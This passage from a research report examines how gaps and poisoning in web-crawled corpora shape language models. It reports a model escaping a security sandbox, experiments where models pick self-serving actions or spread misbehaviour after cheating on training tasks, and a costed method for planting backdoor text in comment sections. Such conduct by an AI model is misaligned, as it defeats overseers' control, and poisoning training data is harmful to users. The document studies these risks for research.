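| Without sites that refuse or news publishers | 42.6 | 27.3 |

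Removing the sites made no clear difference to general knowledge. The model trained without them scored slightly higher only because of WinoGrande, a test that asks what a pronoun refers to. Without that test, the model trained on all sites leads 41.4 to 41.1. The loss of knowledge from the *New York Times* is also uncertain, since a gap of 1.4 points on 1,000 questions could easily be due to chance.

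Republished text helps explain why so little changed. In the full corpus, 0.354% of documents shared a long passage with a *New York Times* page. Removing the newspaper's own site lowered the share to 0.267%, about three-quarters of the original figure. Many of the examples the researchers read were articles that other sites had reprinted.

The models trained without the refusing sites did do worse on factual questions based on tables and lists, and on questions with facts altered to mislead the model. Fan and colleagues suggest that scientific and medical sites supply many of the tables, and that newspapers help models resist false claims. They didn't test either explanation separately.

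For specialised fields, they used a cheaper method. They took a model that had trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without the refusing sites and continued its training for another 100 billion, adding back one group of sites at a time:

| Sites added back | Biomedical research questions | Health and science claims | Facts that change over time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.4 | 44.5 | 52.8 |
| Medical | 63.0 | 46.9 | 53.0 |
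| News | 61.2 | 44.7 | 54.1 |
| Maths and science | 61.6 | 45.6 | 51.9 |

Adding medical sites raised the two medical scores by 1.6 and 2.4 points. Adding unrelated sites moved the same scores by up to 1.1 points, so the gain is probably real but not much larger than the noise. In a shorter run, adding medical sites didn't improve the score on the biomedical questions, which went from 57.4 to 57.0.

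The experiment is good evidence that refusals up to January 2025 did little harm to small models' general knowledge, but weaker evidence about large models. A model with 1.5 billion parameters learns few rare facts even when its training data includes them, so it can't lose much when that text is removed. Fan and colleagues leave open whether the gap grows with model size. More sites have refused crawlers since then, and if the sites that reprint articles do the same, crawlers will find fewer copies of those articles.

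### Partisan text and political leanings

A model can also pick up the opinions in its training text. To measure this, Feng, Park and colleagues built six corpora of about equal size for *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023). Three came from news sites and three from Reddit, with one left-wing, one centrist and one right-wing corpus from each. They then continued pretraining two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each corpus.

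The researchers then gave the models the political compass test, a 62-statement questionnaire that scores economic and social views from −10 to 10. Higher scores mean more right-wing economic views or more conservative social views. RoBERTa filled in a missing word that indicated agreement or disagreement with each statement. GPT-2 wrote a reply, which another program classified as agreeing or disagreeing.

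Left-wing text generally moved the models to the left and right-wing text moved them to the right. The largest change came from left-wing Reddit posts, which took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most changes were much smaller:

| Text added to RoBERTa's training | Average change in social score | Average change in economic score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit posts | 1.60 | 0.61 |
| News articles | 0.64 | 0.90 |

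Training RoBERTa on more partisan text, and for more passes over it, didn't push the model to either extreme. The researchers had removed hateful posts before training, so ordinary political writing was enough to cause the changes.

The leanings also affected misinformation detection. When Feng and colleagues trained the RoBERTa models for this task, those already trained on left-wing text flagged more false claims from right-wing outlets and fewer from left-wing ones, while those trained on right-wing text did the reverse.

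A crawl gap would probably have a much weaker effect than the training in this experiment, where all the added text in each partisan version came from one side. Reliable outlets refuse AI crawlers more often than unreliable ones, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the share of text from sites with partisan audiences rose by only a few percentage points. The political compass test is also a crude measure. Feng and colleagues note that its statements are vague, its scoring is unclear and its issues are mainly Western.

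More recent evidence comes from complete models with public training data. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from the corpora behind three model families and had language models label them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. On average, only 5.4% of the pretraining documents leaned either way, but the left-leaning ones outnumbered the right-leaning ones everywhere:

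| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Pile | Pretraining Pythia | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining Falcon 2 | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining Olmo 3 | 1.77 |
| Example conversations | Later training of Olmo 3 | 6.28 |
| Preferred and rejected answers | Later training of Olmo 3 | 4.46 |

Refusals can't be the main reason for this lean. The Pile dates from 2020, before sites began refusing AI crawlers in large numbers, yet it has the highest ratio of the three pretraining corpora. Right-leaning news outlets also refuse AI crawlers least often, so refusals should shift a corpus to the right.

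Ceron and colleagues also asked the models to respond to 239 statements from European voting guides, in many wordings, and compared the answers with the training documents on eight policy issues. The correlation between the two was 0.88, and it was already present in most models before post-training.

This fits the idea that models absorb opinions from their corpora but doesn't prove it. Positions on the eight issues were similar across the pretraining corpora, so the study can't show that a different corpus would have produced a model with different opinions. GPT-5.4 mini labelled the documents' positions, and any bias it has could have affected the labels.

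### From a crawl gap to a chatbot's opinions

After pretraining, developers train a model further on example conversations and on people's choices between possible answers. This training can hide a bias the model learned from the corpus. If the examples teach a chatbot not to take sides, it may express no opinion on a questionnaire, but the bias might still affect which news stories it labels as false.

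Later training can also add a lean that outweighs the one in the corpus. In Olmo 3's example conversations, the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents was more than three times as high as in its main pretraining corpus. But the match between the data and Olmo 3's positions persisted through later training.

Developers can teach a model to admit that it doesn't know how a harbour's sandbank moves, but they can't teach it the answer until someone supplies the missing information.

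No published study seems to trace a crawl gap all the way to a deployed model's opinions. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured refusals and changes in a corpus but trained no models. Feng and colleagues trained models on partisan text they had chosen, not on a corpus with a real crawl gap.

A full test would be difficult for outsiders, who would have to train two large models on corpora that differed only in the missing text, then give both the same later training. The companies behind the main chatbots don't publish their corpora or their later training data. And if no crawler ever fetched the text, researchers would first have to get it some other way.

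Sites that refuse crawlers are the easiest case to test because archives still hold older copies of many of them. Fan and colleagues have already trained suitable pairs of models, but they tested knowledge and memorisation, not opinions. Giving those models the policy questions would be an inexpensive first step, although models this small might answer too inconsistently to show a modest difference.

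### Can search tools fill the gaps?

Many chatbots can now search the web while they answer, and there is good evidence that looking things up can partly make up for gaps in their training data. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models a Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, accuracy rose dramatically, most of all for rare facts. A simple search program that picked three paragraphs also helped, though it was somewhat less likely to find the right text for rare facts.

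Search tools also get past some refusals. Chen and colleagues found that Anthropic's page fetcher reads robots.txt, but they saw no sign that OpenAI's or xAI's does. Sites refuse these tools less often than they refuse training crawlers. In September 2025, 6.5% of the million most visited sites refused OpenAI's ChatGPT-User, while 10.6% refused its training crawler, GPTBot.

Most of the other barriers remain. A search tool without an account can't read a members' forum, and a page that no search engine has found won't appear in its results. The services that Chen and colleagues tested couldn't read text that appears only after scripts run, and they had further limits:

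| Service | What it missed |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Markdown, XML, CSV and Word files, which it downloaded and then rejected |
| xAI | Everything after the first 0.5 MB of a page |
| Anthropic | Pages that had failed once, for up to about 11 hours after the site had fixed them |

Software may remove some of these limits. For example, an AI agent that controls a browser could fill in the museum's search form if it had information that the museum has a boat register. It still could not find knowledge that nobody has put online.

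A search tool also corrects bias less well than it supplies missing facts. The model chooses the search terms, decides which results to trust, and summarises them. Its training can affect each of these steps. Feng and colleagues' misinformation detectors judged the same claims differently depending on the political text they were trained on. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, models trained without the sites that refuse crawlers were easier to mislead with altered facts, which would be a serious weakness in a model that reads unfamiliar pages.

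Something must also prompt a model to search. When a skipper asks about entering the harbour after a gale, the model may look up only the tide times and weather forecast. If nothing in its training suggests that the north sandbank moves after gales, it may then answer confidently without searching for the sandbank.

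## Is safety-relevant material under-represented?

No study seems to have measured how much safety-relevant text crawlers miss. The indirect evidence is mixed, partly because "safety-relevant" can mean advice that helps people prevent accidents, information that could help someone cause harm, or writing about how AI systems behave.

### Accident reports and safety standards

In the United States, pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can confidentially report dangerous situations to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs and the aviation regulator, the FAA, funds. Anyone can read the reports, but according to NASA's *ASRS Coding Taxonomy*, visitors have to search for them by choosing values from drop-down boxes or typing them in. Visitors can also export up to 10,000 reports at a time from NASA's *ASRS Database Online*. A crawler that doesn't submit forms can't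 search for the reports or export them.

Some of the reports are easier to reach. NASA's *ASRS Database Report Sets* describes PDFs that visitors can download from a link, each containing 50 reports on one topic, such as crew fatigue. But a hundred of these files would hold only half as many reports as one full export.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, also has a search form for its records. The NTSB's *Aviation Accident Database* explains its fields, such as the severity of injuries.

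*Word Embeddings for the Construction Domain* (2016) gives some idea of how much text such forms can hide. To build a corpus about construction, the researchers queried the accident search tool of OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, and got 14,901 injury reports with about 1.5 million words. The 165 pages they took from OSHA's safety topics had only about 38,000 words, so the search tool supplied almost 98% of their OSHA text. They didn't collect the whole OSHA site, so the true share is probably lower. They also got about 2.1 million words of handouts, training materials and research reports from an open library of construction safety, so general advice was plentiful on ordinary pages even though the accounts of individual accidents were behind a form.

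Some agencies publish their accident reports openly. *Towards Safer Operations* (2023) uses public reports of high-pressure gas incidents crawled from a Japanese safety institute.

| Collection | How a reader gets the text | What a crawler can probably reach through links |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US aviation safety reports (ASRS) | Search form | PDFs of 50 selected reports each |
| US air accidents (NTSB) | Search form | Any records that other pages link to |
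| US workplace injuries (OSHA) | Search form | General safety advice |
| Japanese high-pressure gas incidents | Public reports | The reports themselves |
| ISA/IEC 62443, a standard for industrial security | Purchase | Summaries and exam questions |

The last column is an inference from how each collection works. Nobody seems to have published a check of how many of these records are in Common Crawl's index. A researcher could do one fairly easily by looking up a random sample of ASRS reports.

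### Do models know less about paid standards?

ISA/IEC 62443 covers the security of industrial control systems, such as those in power grids and water treatment plants. Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer (2026), in *CyberCertBench*, tested models on questions about this standard and several other subjects. They used 80%, a typical pass mark for professional certificates, as their measure of human competence:

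| Subject of the questions | Result |
| --- | --- |
| General computer security | The best models scored close to 100% |
| Cisco networking | The best models passed |
| Concepts of industrial security | Many of the best models passed |
| ISA/IEC 62443 | Only one model passed, with 81% |
| Fortinet's security products | No model passed, and the best scored 62.4% |

Keppler and colleagues say that specialised industrial knowledge is sparser in web corpora than general IT knowledge. That is plausible, but they didn't examine a corpus. Paid access can't explain the whole pattern either, because the models did worst on Fortinet's products, and Fortinet puts its manuals on an open website. The researchers took their questions from free exam-preparation sites, so some models may have seen the answers in training. The top-scoring models they name date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well pass.

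Models can struggle with precise rules even when the text is public, which is another reason for caution. Anyone can download Hong Kong's fire safety code. In *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (2026), commercial models answered about 80% to 90% of multiple-choice questions on the code correctly. On open questions, experts rated the accuracy of the models tested at only about 50% to 70%, and most answers had major errors.

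Another possible cause is a shortage of worked examples. *Standardizing Intelligence* (2025) argues that a few examples of compliant work may be enough for an expert but not for a model, and that getting more may cost extra.

The best evidence on clinical guidance comes from an experiment by Fan and colleagues. Adding back medical sites that refuse AI crawlers raised two medical scores by about two points. Overall, individual accident reports and paid standards are probably under-represented in open corpora, but general safety advice probably isn't.

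### Removing dangerous knowledge on purpose

Missing text might also make a model less dangerous. Some kinds of training data contribute much more than others to dangerous capabilities, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Technical facts, for example, are precise and often appear in few documents, so a model has little else to learn them from if those documents are missing.

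Nobody seems to have tested this with text that crawlers missed by accident. The nearest experiments removed text deliberately. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did so for dual-use biology, meaning biology with both beneficial and harmful applications:

1. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject.
2. They removed every pretraining document that contained at least two of these terms, 8.42% of the total.
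3. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered and unfiltered text, using 550 billion tokens for each.
4. They compared the models on a multiple-choice test of harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones.

A model could score 46% on the test by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a harder version in which the model rated each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects showed no clear loss.

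This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, but the models still resisted relearning it. Safeguards added after pretraining usually failed with less than a tenth as much retraining.

The filtered models still did well when given a passage containing the answer, so a search tool could undo much of the benefit of filtering. The researchers point out that a person could use the same search tool without the model, so the model would add little. Filtering would still protect against people who can't find the text themselves.

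### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot tried something similar with hacking skills before it released its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
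| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the cyberattack material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without it and released | 81% |

The score rose by 47.7 points from K3 to K3.1 Pro despite the removal. It would have risen by 57.2 points if the material had been kept, so the removal prevented only about a sixth of the gain.

The small effect is not very surprising. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3 (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*), so it kept whatever K3 learned from the web in pretraining. Moonshot removed security material only from two later stages (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot deliberately kept the general coding tasks, and a good programmer can work out a lot about software flaws without reading about attacks. The test also gave the model the program's source code and a hint.

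The result is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a crawler missed hacking material from the start. But it suggests that removing text works less well for a skill that a model can build from general ability than for specific facts.

### Why accidental gaps protect less

Crawlers miss pages because of barriers such as paywalls and search forms, which usually have nothing to do with whether the content is dangerous, whereas a filter designed to remove a subject checks every page in the corpus for it.

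Suppose that 200 documents online explain a dangerous procedure. Missing half of them in a crawl would leave 100, while filtering out 98% of the 200 would leave four. On trivia questions, the accuracy of the open model BLOOM fell by roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold drop in the number of relevant documents. If the same trend applied to questions about the procedure, the incomplete crawl would lower accuracy by about 3 points and the filter by about 17.

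The crawl gap could be even smaller, because information blocked in one place often appears elsewhere, such as in a free preprint or a textbook. Useful fragments can also turn up in unexpected places. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that undesired text often sits inside otherwise harmless documents, and that early language models sometimes knew things seemingly absent from their training data.

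An accidental gap can also exclude safety information. A paywall around a chemistry journal hides an article's warnings along with its method. If a developer later buys a licence to the journal, the gap can close without anyone checking the consequences.

Deliberate filtering also has drawbacks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to the quality of the dataset. But developers who filter text deliberately can test whether the model still knows enough about the subject and adjust the filter, which they can't do for a gap they don't know about.

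Filtering also seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a tendency, such as writing abusive text, doesn't depend on precise facts from a few documents. In some earlier experiments, models trained without toxic text were easier to trick into harmful behaviour after safety training. Those researchers suspected that a model sometimes has to understand bad behaviour to avoid it.

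### What is missing from writing about AI

A lot of writing about AI is easy to crawl, since researchers post papers on open servers and discuss them on public forums. Individual incidents may also have their own pages. For example, OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) describes how K3 reached the internet during a security test because of a configuration error. But crawlers miss companies' internal evaluations and incidents that nobody has reported.

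The public record is also uneven. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) classified 6,639 incidents. Of these, 6,297 came from databases of software vulnerabilities, which contain detailed technical text, and only 342 came from a database of harms and controversies involving AI, which were mostly summaries of news stories. The databases have different purposes, so these numbers don't show how common each kind of incident is. But they suggest that the text available for training includes many engineers' accounts of software flaws and far fewer accounts of AI systems causing harm.

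The bias from missing cases depends on how they differ from the public ones, and here even its direction is unclear. Companies may keep embarrassing failures private, which would make the public record too favourable. But journalists rarely write about AI systems that work as intended, which could make the record too negative.

### Does text about AI change how a model behaves?

The tone of this writing could matter because a chatbot may learn from its training text how AI systems normally behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts and kinds of text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For two more, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well.

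They then gave each model situations with two possible actions, such as making its successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. Some situations came from articles and had matching synthetic documents. Others came from textbooks and had no matching documents, to test whether the effect spread to new situations.

| Pretraining text about AI | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
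| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would choose badly 50% of the time, so the model trained on ordinary web text had a slight preference for good behaviour. Adding bad examples raised its rate of bad choices only to about chance on the article questions, and made no difference on the textbook questions. Adding good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to the textbook questions.

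The comparison with the second version is harder to interpret. The list of terms used to remove AI text flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, so it probably removed a lot of text besides discussions of how AI systems behave.

The benefit of the good examples lasted through chatbot training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on them made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on bad examples throughout pretraining also behaved better than the ordinary one after chatbot training. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may more easily correct bad behaviour that a model has already learned to recognise. But other ways of adding bad examples, later in pretraining, did make the finished chatbot worse.

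The timing of the good examples mattered less. When about 500 million tokens of them were added near the very end of pretraining, the rate of bad choices after chatbot training was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when about ten times as much text was spread throughout pretraining. The added text also slightly lowered average scores on general tests, by 2 to 4 points.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes related evidence from researchers at Anthropic, who studied models that learned to cheat on their training tasks and then began to misbehave in other ways. Training a model on documents that broke the association between cheating and being bad stopped the wider misbehaviour. Tice and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of spread with their good examples, but did not succeed.

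These experiments make it plausible that missing text about AI could affect a model's behaviour, but they don't show that the gaps in real crawls have this effect. Tice and colleagues added millions of documents written for the purpose, some closely matched to the test questions. Their models were small, and the tests asked them to choose between two written options, which is much simpler than acting in the world. Nobody has measured the amount or tone of the writing about AI that crawlers miss.

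Collecting more safety-relevant material wouldn't always be an improvement. Tice and colleagues warn that detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help the model infer when someone is monitoring it. The absence of an internal evaluation from the training data could therefore slightly benefit safety, even if researchers would have found the evaluation useful.

### Planted comments

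Easily crawled text can be a problem too. Misinformation sites refuse AI crawlers less often than reliable news sites do, and many ordinary pages let strangers add comments, so someone who wants to influence a model could plant text where crawlers will find it.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates how often this would work. The researchers looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced existing comments in stored copies of the pages with short planted questions and answers, then ran the pages through the extraction and filtering steps used for the Olmo 3 corpus:

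| Stage | Share that passes |
| --- | --- |
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The planted comment survives extraction | 71.9% |
| The page survives filtering | 5.5% |

Multiplying these gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13% of all pages. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Olmo 3's corpus, which is 0.067%.

Earlier research found that about 250 documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden phrase that makes a model misbehave. At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would need to try about 186,000 random pages to get 250 planted comments into the corpus. Only about 6,300 of those pages would have comments, so an attacker who could identify them in advance would need far fewer attempts.

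The real number is probably higher, because the estimate treats every page with comments as open to the attacker, but many sites moderate comments or block automated posting. The estimate also starts from pages that Common Crawl has already fetched, so the attacker would need CCBot to return after posting, which it may not do for a long time.

The way a crawler reads pages makes a large difference to which planted text it collects:

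| Planted text | Crawler that saves the server's response | Crawler that also runs scripts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comments | Usually collects them as ordinary text | Collects them too |
| Adverts placed by an automated network | Collects only empty placeholders | Loads the adverts, mostly outside the page's own text |

The study concludes that such adverts aren't a practical way to plant text, because their content doesn't reach the plain text that corpus builders use. Comments do reach the plain text, and a crawler that runs scripts might collect more of them, since some sites load comments by script.

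The researchers also trained several models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. Without planted text, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 52.5% of comparisons. This rose to 63.7% when one token in 100,000 was planted, and to 71.5% at one in 1,000. Most of the effect disappeared after chatbot training with no planted text. The largest model then preferred the favoured company in about 54% of comparisons at either rate, compared with 51.3% for a clean model.

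Planted comments therefore seem to be a weak way to change a large chatbot's opinions, at least when later training is clean. They could still create backdoors, which can survive later training. The risk may be greater in languages with little text online, where the same number of comments would make up a larger share of the text in that language.

A corpus builder could protect a model by removing all comments during extraction, or by filtering them more strictly than the main text. But removing them all would also remove comments that warn readers about dangerous advice. For example, a reader's correction under a faulty repair guide may be the only warning on the page, and an extractor that removes it would still keep the dangerous instructions.
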